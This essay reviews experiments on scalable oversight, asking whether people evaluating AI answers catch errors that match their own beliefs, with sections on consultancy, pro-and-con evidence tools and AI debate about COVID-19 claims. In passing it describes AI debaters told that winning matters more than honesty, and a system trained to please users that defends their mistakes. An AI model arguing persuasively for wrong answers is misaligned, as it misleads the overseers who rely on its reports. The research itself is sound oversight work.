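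In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases on average, and the first person disagreed with it in 13%. In the remaining 10% or so, both were wrong, and the error would have gone through without review. Even when the first person objected to a wrong answer, the second person sided with the AI slightly more often than not. Some questions mislead most people, so a second opinion isn't an independent chance at the right answer.

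The researchers didn't use strong or mistaken prior beliefs as a criterion for choosing these tasks. Where a misconception is common, the evaluator and the AI are likely to share errors more often, especially if the AI learned from text that contains it. In an experiment on AI debates about COVID-19 claims, errors that the AI confirmed also persisted, even though the judges had recorded their first judgments. Independent aggregation fails where the evaluator's beliefs match the AI's errors, because checking stops when the two agree.

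Errors that the first person shares with the AI never reach the second person, so choosing a second person with different beliefs won't catch them. Developers would also have to check a random sample of the agreed answers against a reliable source or with a specialist. In the example, they would expect to find 12 or 13 errors in every 100 agreed answers if the errors were independent, and about 26 if the first person shared all of the AI's errors. A few hundred checks would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, provided the checkers don't hold the same misconception.

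## Showing arguments for both answers before questioning the AI

Someone who knows little about contract law can't easily see what is wrong with an AI system's answer to a legal question, but an AI can write the case against it. In *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues gave people AI-written arguments for both possible answers before letting them question an AI about the problem. The idea came partly from the 1984 experiments on considering the opposite.

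The prior belief here is that the AI is usually right, not a belief about law or medicine. This belief was true, since the AI answered three out of four questions correctly, and participants were told in the instructions that it was right most of the time. Every answer from the AI is congenial to someone who holds this belief, so the experiment can cover only two of the four cells, true congenial answers and false congenial answers.

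### Four hard questions and a conversation

The 192 online participants answered four questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They began by giving their answer as a probability, and were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Half of them then read an argument for each answer, with a warning that at least one of the two must contain a mistake and that both might. All the participants then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. They weren't allowed to use the web.

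The preprint is inconsistent about which model wrote these arguments. The main text says it was GPT-4, a stronger model, but an appendix says it was ChatGPT 3.5. The appendix is probably right, because the discussion section describes the arguments as a debate between versions of the model that people questioned. If GPT-4 did write them, any benefit could have come from its greater knowledge rather than from people seeing both sides.

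Recchia and colleagues used log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) to measure how far people moved towards the answer the AI had given when asked directly before the experiment. People who hadn't read the arguments moved by 1.60 on average, which multiplies the odds by about five and would take someone from 50% confidence to 83%. Those who had read them moved by 1.07, which multiplies the odds by about three and would take the same person to 74%. If a source is right three times in four, its answer should take a person with no other information from 50% to 75%. By that standard, people who read both arguments moved about the right distance, and the others moved too far.

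The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy in the planned tests. People who read them gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. Only the group without arguments did significantly worse than the AI, but that doesn't show that the arguments helped, because it doesn't compare the two groups directly.

In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were more often right on the questions that the AI got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, it would amount to about 16 points there. The p-value was below 0.001, which justifies a second experiment, but this analysis can't establish the benefit alone because unplanned analyses are more likely to turn up differences due to chance.

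Even a real gain of this kind wouldn't prove that people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that without the arguments, someone would end up 85% confident in one of the AI's right answers and 55% confident in one of its wrong ones. The two groups differed by an average of 0.53 in log-odds, and subtracting that amount lowers these figures to 77% and 42%. The person now doubts both answers more, but changes sides only on the wrong one. The data fit this account, since a planned test found no sign that the arguments widened the gap between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones. Developers who collect only verdicts would still benefit, but not with a more persuasive AI whose wrong answers people believed as firmly as its right ones.

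People who read both arguments also gave worse probabilities. Their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but the people who didn't see the arguments were more confident in an AI that was usually right. Suppose one person gives every AI answer a probability of 60% and another gives it 75%. The more trusting person scores better if the AI is right three-quarters of the time (0.375 versus 0.42), but worse if it is right only half the time (0.625 versus 0.52). These figures add the errors for both possible answers, as the published scores appear to do.

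This explanation works only if the arguments left many people well below 75% confidence in AI answers that were right, because trusting the AI more improves the score only up to 75%. A person who gives every AI answer a 90% chance of being right also scores 0.42. The study's other measures of calibration showed no difference between the groups.

The transcripts show how people caught errors. Each participant faced one question that the AI had got wrong beforehand, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could simply have followed it. In 40 others, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

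### Web research with the AI's answer in view

One weakness of this experiment is that participants could check the AI only against itself. The version of *Confirmation bias* published in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, treats that experiment as preliminary and focuses on a longer study in which people could search the web. In the longer study, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. The topics were much the same. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes on research and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

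Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to test its answer. One problem asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the verb. GPT-4's suggestions included looking up the exact meaning of each verb.

These research questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which is not a significant difference. Both groups moved equally far towards the AI's wrong answers, but the group with the research questions moved less towards its right ones.

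The quality of the suggestions may partly explain the result. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on the twelve problems it had got wrong were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. Incentives may also matter. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). The remaining 39 received $15 for every right answer and could stop early if more research seemed pointless, and this smaller group showed no significant difference.

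More worryingly, after 20 minutes of searching, people in both groups were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Paying participants for right answers didn't prevent this. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as support. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

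Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers didn't help the evaluators. The ten people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the 95% interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%. Recchia and colleagues also recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

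The spread of the scores may be more informative than the average. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%, worse than nearly all of them. Among people who saw the AI's answers but no research questions, the standard deviation was only 4 points. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The smaller spread suggests they tended to miss the same questions, as people who follow the same AI would. A majority vote among such people would correct few of the AI's errors.

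### Why a mostly correct AI is a hard baseline

In both studies, the researchers compared their remedy with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would itself give. In most experiments on AI debate, the researchers instead assign the consultant a side, so that it is right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several of these experiments and reports that judges are less accurate with such a consultant than with a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy with a single expert did not change significantly, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

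Always trusting a consultant of this kind gives an accuracy of 50%, so a protocol can beat it without being good enough to improve on an AI that is usually right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and judges correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reject a share *r* of its right answers, then:

accuracy = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Judging an AI's answers beats simply trusting them only if *c*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers that judges reject, *r* is the share of right answers they reject, and *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. If the AI is right half the time, judges only need to reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. If it is right 75% of the time, that share must be more than three times as large, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than nineteen times as large.

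The 192 participants who questioned GPT-3.5 corrected 37.5% of its errors. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The table shows how judges with these rates would do with other AI systems.

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy of always trusting it | Accuracy of these judges | Effect of judging |
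|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | −15 points |

The judges are equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones in every row, yet they look helpful in the first row and harmful in the others. Real judges would presumably trust a better AI more, which would shrink the loss in the last row but also lead them to catch fewer of the AI's errors.

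Developers care about more than total accuracy, however. A rater who always accepted the AI's answers would have scored 75%, more than either group of participants in the first experiment, but developers would have learned nothing from verdicts that only repeated those answers. A remedy that helps raters catch more errors can therefore be useful even if they score lower than they would by always trusting the AI, provided that someone more expert can check the answers they reject.

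The term open consultancy comes from *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by Fabien Roger that describes a harder test, in which developers train the AI to choose the answer and justification that evaluators find most convincing. Recchia and colleagues used ordinary answers from models without this training and still failed to beat those answers. They knew of no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using answers that the stronger model itself proposes, but it studies debate mainly as a way to label answers for training rather than as an aid to people.

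### An earlier success reanalysed

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One set of 100 questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

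| Accuracy | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought that the participants' ways of questioning the AI had helped. Some participants asked about each answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to check whether the AI was consistent. Others asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them first. Recchia and colleagues gave these tips to participants in their first experiment.

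But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people answered exam questions less accurately after longer conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern held in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggest that participants may often have followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's.

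A rough calculation shows that this rule could account for the whole gain. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options. To be right 57% of the time, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the AI's answer on the remaining 57% of questions, and it is right on 57% of those, their total accuracy is 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 76%, close to the actual 75%. The calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on questions people can't answer, which may overestimate its accuracy, so the close match is partly luck.

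The rule helps less with better models. If an AI is right 90% of the time, people who know 43% of the answers would raise its accuracy by only about four percentage points, even if they were never mistaken about what they knew. And since the rule doesn't require anyone to examine the AI's arguments, its success isn't evidence that people can spot errors in subjects they don't know.

People probably ask more about harder questions, which they would more often get wrong anyway, so the link between long conversations and wrong answers doesn't show that questioning the AI does harm. The rule also can't explain the gain on the stories, where participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Many of these participants asked the AI for a quotation and looked it up in the text. This suggests that people can improve on an AI when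 they have a quick and reliable way to check what it tells them, which participants in the experiment with GPT-3.5 lacked.

Bowman and colleagues were cautious about their results. They had removed one participant from each group of five for doing too well without the AI, and everyone learned the right answer after each question, which real evaluators can't expect. When participants' combined votes on exam questions gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

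### Confirmation bias or reasonable deference

Much of what participants did in these experiments was reasonable. They knew little about the topics and knew that the AI was usually right, so accepting its answer was a sensible way to be right as often as possible. A person can do this without seeking or interpreting evidence in a biased way.

It can even be reasonable to become more confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Suppose someone is 75% confident in the AI's answer and searches for evidence against it. The search has a 30% chance of turning up a contradiction if the answer is wrong, and a 5% chance of turning up an apparent one if the answer is right. Someone who finds a contradiction should drop to 33% confidence, but someone who finds none should rise to 80%, even on questions where the AI is wrong.

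But deference alone can't explain why average confidence in wrong answers rose in the study with web searches. In the example, 70% of the searches on wrong answers find nothing and 30% find a contradiction, so average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to about 66%. Whatever the numbers, research can't on average raise people's confidence in wrong answers if they judge correctly how strong their evidence is.

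Confirmation bias is one explanation. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims in its argument. A wrong legal answer can describe the facts and most of the rules correctly, so anyone who checks it point by point will find many that are right. Participants may also have overestimated how much a layperson can learn from 20 minutes of searching. Or the web pages they found may have been misleading in the same way as the AI, which had learned from similar text. The AI was wrong on only twelve questions, so a few misleading sources could have affected the average.

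To separate these explanations, researchers could give people the same question and randomly assign them to read an AI argument for the right answer, an AI argument for the wrong answer, or no argument. If misleading sources were the cause, people who read no argument should also drift towards the wrong answer as they searched. If confirmation bias was the cause, the two groups that read an argument should move further apart during the search, because people in each would find support for the argument they had read.

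### When evaluators can guess what the AI would answer

An AI's answer can influence evaluators before any oversight method begins if they know what the AI has claimed or believe they know what it would claim. Recchia and colleagues call this the implicit consultancy effect. In their example, an evaluator must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator already knows what the model claims, has seen it be right about many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

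In such a case, hiding the answer achieves little. A debate between two AIs may also start on unequal terms if the judge can tell which side the AI would take when asked directly. Showing arguments for both answers could have the same problem. Participants read the two arguments before they questioned the AI, but they could then ask it the original question by clicking a button, and its answer could reveal which argument matched its own view.

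The two experiments don't measure this effect, because everyone in the main comparisons could learn the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues propose that researchers testing an oversight method first show judges the AI's ordinary answer, to create the trust that evaluators may bring to real work, and then check whether the method still helps. Researchers could also ask another group to guess the AI's answer without seeing it. If that group's verdicts leaned towards their guesses as strongly as other people's verdicts leaned towards the AI's actual answer, withholding the answer would not protect judges from the bias.

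## Pro-and-con evidence and simulated multi-speaker debates

Some tools show people both sides of a question without asking them to choose between two contestants. A search engine can list evidence for and against a proposal, and a chatbot can play several characters who disagree about it. Users form their own opinions or make their own decisions, unlike the people who read two written arguments and then questioned an AI about them, or the judges of AI debates on COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

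Such a tool can stop someone from accepting an error that fits their beliefs only if three things happen. The tool must present an argument against the answer (exposure), the person must take it in (attention), and the person must then reject the answer because of it (correction). People can skip an argument they are shown, and those who take it in may still accept the answer. Edwards and Smith's students, for example, spent longer on unwelcome arguments but still rated them as weaker.

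### Debates among AI-generated characters

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, compared a debate among AI-generated characters with an older debiasing strategy, a search engine that sorts results by the side they support. They recruited 40 people aged 18 to 34, mostly students, and had usable data from 39. The eight topics included abortion, animal testing, universal basic income and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. Each participant explored four topics with the search engine and four with the debate, in random order. Before and after each topic, participants rated their position and their confidence in it on five-point scales.

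The search engine showed excerpts for and against each proposal side by side. For the debate, GPT-4 generated characters with different professions and backgrounds, and each character contributed one argument per round. Participants could edit, replace or delete characters. The researchers had planned to base the arguments on web sources, but dropped this feature because it made the debate too slow.

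An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each argument and how many times their eyes rested on it. Shi and colleagues adjusted these figures for text length and calculated the share of attention given to arguments against the participant's initial view. A share of 50% would mean equal attention to both sides.

On average, participants spent 54% of their viewing time on opposing arguments with the search engine and 52% with the debate. The difference isn't significant. The 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the search engine to 2 points in favour of the debate, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large advantage for the debate.

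The debate didn't change beliefs more than the search engine did, either. Shi and colleagues measured belief change by multiplying the number of steps a participant moved from their initial position by the participant's average confidence. The average score was 0.47 with the search engine and 0.40 with the debate. If the confidence scale runs from 1 to 5, a one-step move with middling confidence scores 3, so these averages are equivalent to one such move in every six to eight topics.

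We can't tell from this whether both tools reduce confirmation bias or neither does, because every participant saw opposing material in both conditions. The small average move away from initial views might also have happened without any reading, because the analysis excluded topics on which a participant started out neutral, and people who start near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than away from it.

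Participants in the debate could avoid disagreement by choosing characters who agreed with them, an option the search engine didn't offer. They chose about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed, although several said in interviews that they had tried to pick a balanced group or had looked for opponents.

The measure of attention partly hides this preference, because it divides attention by the number of characters on each side. Suppose a participant chooses three characters who agree with them and two who don't, and spends equally long on each. The measure gives 50%, although 60% of the participant's reading time went to characters who agreed with them. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants saw only one side because they had chosen characters from only that side, although these are the trials in which the debate failed most completely to expose people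 to opposing views. Excluding these trials and neutral participants left 225 of 312 trials.

Shi and colleagues still see a benefit for people whose questionnaire answers showed a strong general tendency towards confirmation bias. Such people paid less attention to opposing arguments, and this link seemed weaker in the debate. But the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, either for viewing time (p = 0.085) or for the number of times their eyes rested on the text (p = 0.150). A new experiment would need to confirm the benefit.

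Longer viewing time may not mean that people are more open to opposing views. The researchers suggest that the search engine's dense academic excerpts took more effort to read, and people may also read an opposing argument slowly because they are looking for flaws. One participant trusted the search engine's sources and read beyond the summaries, but said, "I don't think it's going to affect my opinion".

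Even a larger change of belief would not have shown that people had corrected errors. Most of the topics were policy questions with no agreed answer, so someone who moved away from their initial view may have moved towards a better position or a worse one.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, replaces the AI's recommendation with evidence for and against each option, which people can consult when they want to. Miller argued that people who receive a recommendation often barely engage with its explanation. Without a recommendation, they would have to weigh the options themselves. A task with known answers can show whether pro-and-con evidence improves decisions.

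*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 online participants in Germany. Each saw 20 characteristics of four real people, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants received £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that correctly classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

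Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups and compared their Brier scores (lower is better). Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, about half what they would score on the scale used in the experiment with GPT-3.5.

| | Average Brier score | Average seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
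| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the groups did not differ significantly in the overall test. Compared with no AI, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.01 better to 0.07 worse, so a substantial benefit is unlikely, at least for this task.

Of the 91 people in the Evaluative AI group, 57 opened the evidence on both sides for all four estimates. Participants usually opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, and Kornowicz concludes that they engaged only superficially. But clicks measure exposure better than attention, and these participants spent about ten seconds longer on each estimate than people without AI. Failure to open the evidence can't fully explain the result, because people who always had it in view didn't do significantly better than those without AI.

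Participants' descriptions of how they decided give another hint about attention. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the Evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI may have left part of the thinking to it, which is what Evaluative AI was meant to prevent.

The evidence may also have contained less disagreement than its layout suggested. Kornowicz produced it with SHAP, a method that splits a model's prediction into a contribution from each characteristic. A university degree might raise the estimated probability of a high income, and part-time work might lower it. Because these contributions make up the prediction, anyone who compares the pro and con lists can see which outcome the model favors. When the model is wrong, the balance of the evidence is wrong too, and there is no independent critic to point this out. The study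 compared overall scores, so it doesn't show whether people rejected more of the model's errors.

An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues had a more favourable result. According to Kornowicz, they found that evidence for several options led to better decisions than recommendations or explanations alone, without taking longer. Their participants completed 12 tasks, classifying house prices as low, medium or high from six features, and could see some of the evidence from the start. Kornowicz's participants completed four tasks with 20 characteristics and saw no evidence until they asked for it. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and two have a plausible reason: six features are easier to weigh than 20, and evidence already in view is harder to ignore.

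Kornowicz also added a group without AI. The earlier experiment had no such group, so its favourable result shows an advantage over other kinds of AI help, but not over people working alone.

### Explaining why a likely human choice is wrong

General evidence for and against an option may not address the mistake a particular person is about to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations designed to address that mistake by comparing the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make.

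Their 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, 62-year-old Natalie, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons why pilates suits her. A contrastive explanation names resistance training as the choice many people would make, and adds that it may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the human choice with a model trained on the answers of people who had worked without AI.

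Participants first completed five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and finally five more alone. In the table, the results for the final tasks measure learning and account for how well participants did at the start.

| | Right during the 14 tasks | Right afterwards, alone | Wrong AI suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
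| Contrast with likely human choice | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random choice | 54% | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with participant's own choice | 57% | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more when the explanation addressed a likely human choice than when it only justified the AI's suggestion. Their decisions during the 14 tasks were not significantly worse, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 0.39 standard deviations. But they accepted just as many of the AI's wrong suggestions.

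The researchers designed these wrong suggestions to be close to congenial errors. They simulated the AI and made it wrong on four of the 14 tasks, where it suggested the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, according to the model of human choices. Participants with AI help were right 14% of the time on these four tasks, compared with 29% for people without AI. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of errors may have increased reliance on the AI. They didn't record each person's belief before the suggestion appeared, except in the group that answered first, so a suggestion that was congenial to most people may not have been congenial to everyone.

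The explanations couldn't help much with these errors, because they supported the AI's suggestion even when it was wrong. In those cases, the alternative they mentioned was the second most likely wrong choice, so participants read about two wrong exercises and were given reasons to choose the more popular one. Because a contrastive explanation opposes what the person probably thinks and supports the AI's suggestion, it can correct a person's mistake when the AI is right, but it adds support for the AI's error when the AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases where the alternative is better than the AI's suggestion. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced acceptance of an AI's wrong verdicts.

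Answering first didn't protect people here, although the 2021 meal experiment found that making people think before accepting a suggestion reduced their acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers suggest that explaining why someone's own choice is inferior may be especially persuasive. The design also reinforced shared mistakes, because participants whose first answer matched the AI's suggestion read an ordinary explanation of why it was right. Since the AI's errors were popular human choices, some participants must have read reasons for a mistake they had already made.

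Across the groups with AI, people who felt more connected to it, on a scale that included trust, accepted more wrong suggestions but were also more accurate overall. This is expected because the AI was right on 10 of the 14 tasks. A study that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this downside of trust.

People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking also seem to have learned more from the contrastive explanations. They were right 52% of the time afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that debates would help the people least inclined to consider other views. Knowing more about exercises might also help people catch an AI's errors later, but the experiment didn't test this because the final tasks came without AI suggestions. It also didn't measure how long the learning lasted.

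### From exposure to correction

| | Exposure | Attention | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Which characters participants chose | Eye movements | Not measured, only change of opinion |
| Kornowicz | Whether participants opened the evidence | Indirectly, through time and written accounts | Not measured separately from overall accuracy |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Built into the contrastive explanations | Not measured directly | Acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions |

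Getting raters to pay more attention to opposing arguments can correct more errors only if those arguments also change their verdicts for the better. Suppose a rater would accept 70 of 100 wrong answers that fit their beliefs. A tool adds an opposing argument to each answer, and the rater reads half of these arguments carefully. If a fifth of the arguments read change the rater's verdict, the number of wrong answers accepted falls to 63. If the rater reads all the arguments with an equally open mind, it falls to 56. But if the rater reads the additional arguments only to refute them, the number stays at 63 even though the rater has read twice as many.

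An AI can also argue against right answers, so the tool helps the rater tell right answers from wrong ones only if its arguments against the wrong ones are more convincing.

To find out whether they are, researchers could give raters right and wrong answers to judge and record what each rater believes beforehand. They could randomly assign raters to see no opposing argument, to have one available on request, or to summarise one before giving a verdict. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether requiring raters to engage with the argument has any effect beyond that of making it available.

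For the wrong answers, researchers could also vary the objection. Half of the raters would read one that identifies the mistake, and half would read an equally fluent one that misses it. If both groups reject the answer equally often, they are responding to the presence of an objection rather than its content.

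## AI debate with judges who hold opposed beliefs about COVID-19

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, so researchers who know the right answer can count how many errors the arguments corrected. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this with judges who held opposed beliefs about COVID-19.

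### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

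In their example, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places. Each AI raises the objection most likely to win, so the debate follows a single line through a much larger tree of possible arguments and stops at a point the judge can assess.

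Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks one AI's answer and proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple classifier, had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing them. The lies that succeeded were mostly about the digits 8 and 9.

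People have weak spots of this kind too. Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument will change a judge's mind if one AI opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. The honest AI's reply may depend on premises that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and COVID-19 is one such subject.

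### 448 debates and 448 consultancies

Rahman and colleagues selected 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One of the true claims is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

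At the start of each session, the judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, and the judge could respond in each. The judge then gave a final verdict, another confidence rating and a written reason. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

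The judges recorded a first judgment in both formats, so that step can't explain any difference between the two. The debates differed from the original proposal, in which both AIs choose their own answers and may agree. Here one debater always had to defend a falsehood, and both debaters received the instruction that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

### Accuracy in the two belief groups

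Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. With a consultant, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues report that the 10 percentage point difference in final accuracy is significant.

| Share of judgments that were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
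| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. As a result, accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics. The smaller difference is not significant (p = 0.2), although a caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for it.

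The study doesn't establish that debate works better for people with mainstream beliefs. When the researchers tested whether the advantage of debate differed between the groups, the odds ratio was 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, which is compatible with no difference.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended it, and 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. If they reacted the same way to open consultancy, an AI whose own answers were right about 70% of the time would make them as accurate as debate did. A more persuasive consultant can make the usual consultancy baseline look worse. *Confirmation bias* reports that Khan and colleagues found judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

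### What happened to congenial errors

The published figures are detailed enough to show whether debate corrected errors that judges already believed or only stopped them from making new ones, which overall accuracy alone doesn't show. In the 232 debates with mainstream judges, 149 first judgments and 165 final ones were right, and judges changed their answer 56 times. The number of right answers rose by 16, so 36 of those changes must have been from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The same calculation for the sceptical judges gives 38 and 23.

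Rahman and colleagues report the consultancy results separately by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. In the table, a wrong first answer counts as a prior belief, so an AI that argues for it is defending an error the judge already believes.

| | Wrong first judgments corrected | Right first judgments abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
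| Consultancy, all sessions | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Consultant argued for the judge's first answer | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |
| Consultant argued against the judge's first answer | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |

These counts are calculated from rounded percentages, and no significance test accompanies the comparison of correction rates.

Debate's overall advantage over consultancy came from protecting right answers, since judges corrected about the same share of their errors after each. Debate produced 45 more right final judgments. Eight of these were there from the start, because judges began the debates with 283 right answers and the consultancies with 275. The other 37 are the net result of 42 fewer harmful reversals and five fewer corrective ones. In consultancy, 71 of the 85 harmful reversals happened when the consultant argued for the wrong answer to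 a judge who had been right. In a debate, that judge also hears someone defend the right answer.

Debate compares more favourably with consultancy when the consultant repeats the judge's mistake. Judges then corrected 19% of their errors, compared with 45% after a debate. Mainstream judges corrected 9% after these consultancies and 43% after a debate, while sceptics corrected 28% and 46%, though the consultancy figure for each group is based on fewer than fifty sessions. A system trained to please its users would tend to behave like this consultant, so this comparison may be the most relevant one for oversight.

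Judges who started out wrong corrected 75% of their errors when a consultant argued for the right answer, far more than in a debate. But developers can't arrange for this without already knowing the answer. If they chose the consultant's side by tossing a coin, judges who started out wrong would correct just under half of their errors, about as many as in a debate. Judges who started out right would abandon about 31% of their correct answers, twice as many as in a debate.

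Judges who felt sure of a wrong answer were harder to correct. Among those whose initial confidence was above 70, a third of wrong answers changed after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. The difference isn't significant, but there is no sign that debate is better at correcting firmly held errors. At low initial confidence, 62% changed after a debate and 54% after a consultancy, which isn't a significant difference either. Debate significantly reduced harmful reversals at every level of confidence, however.

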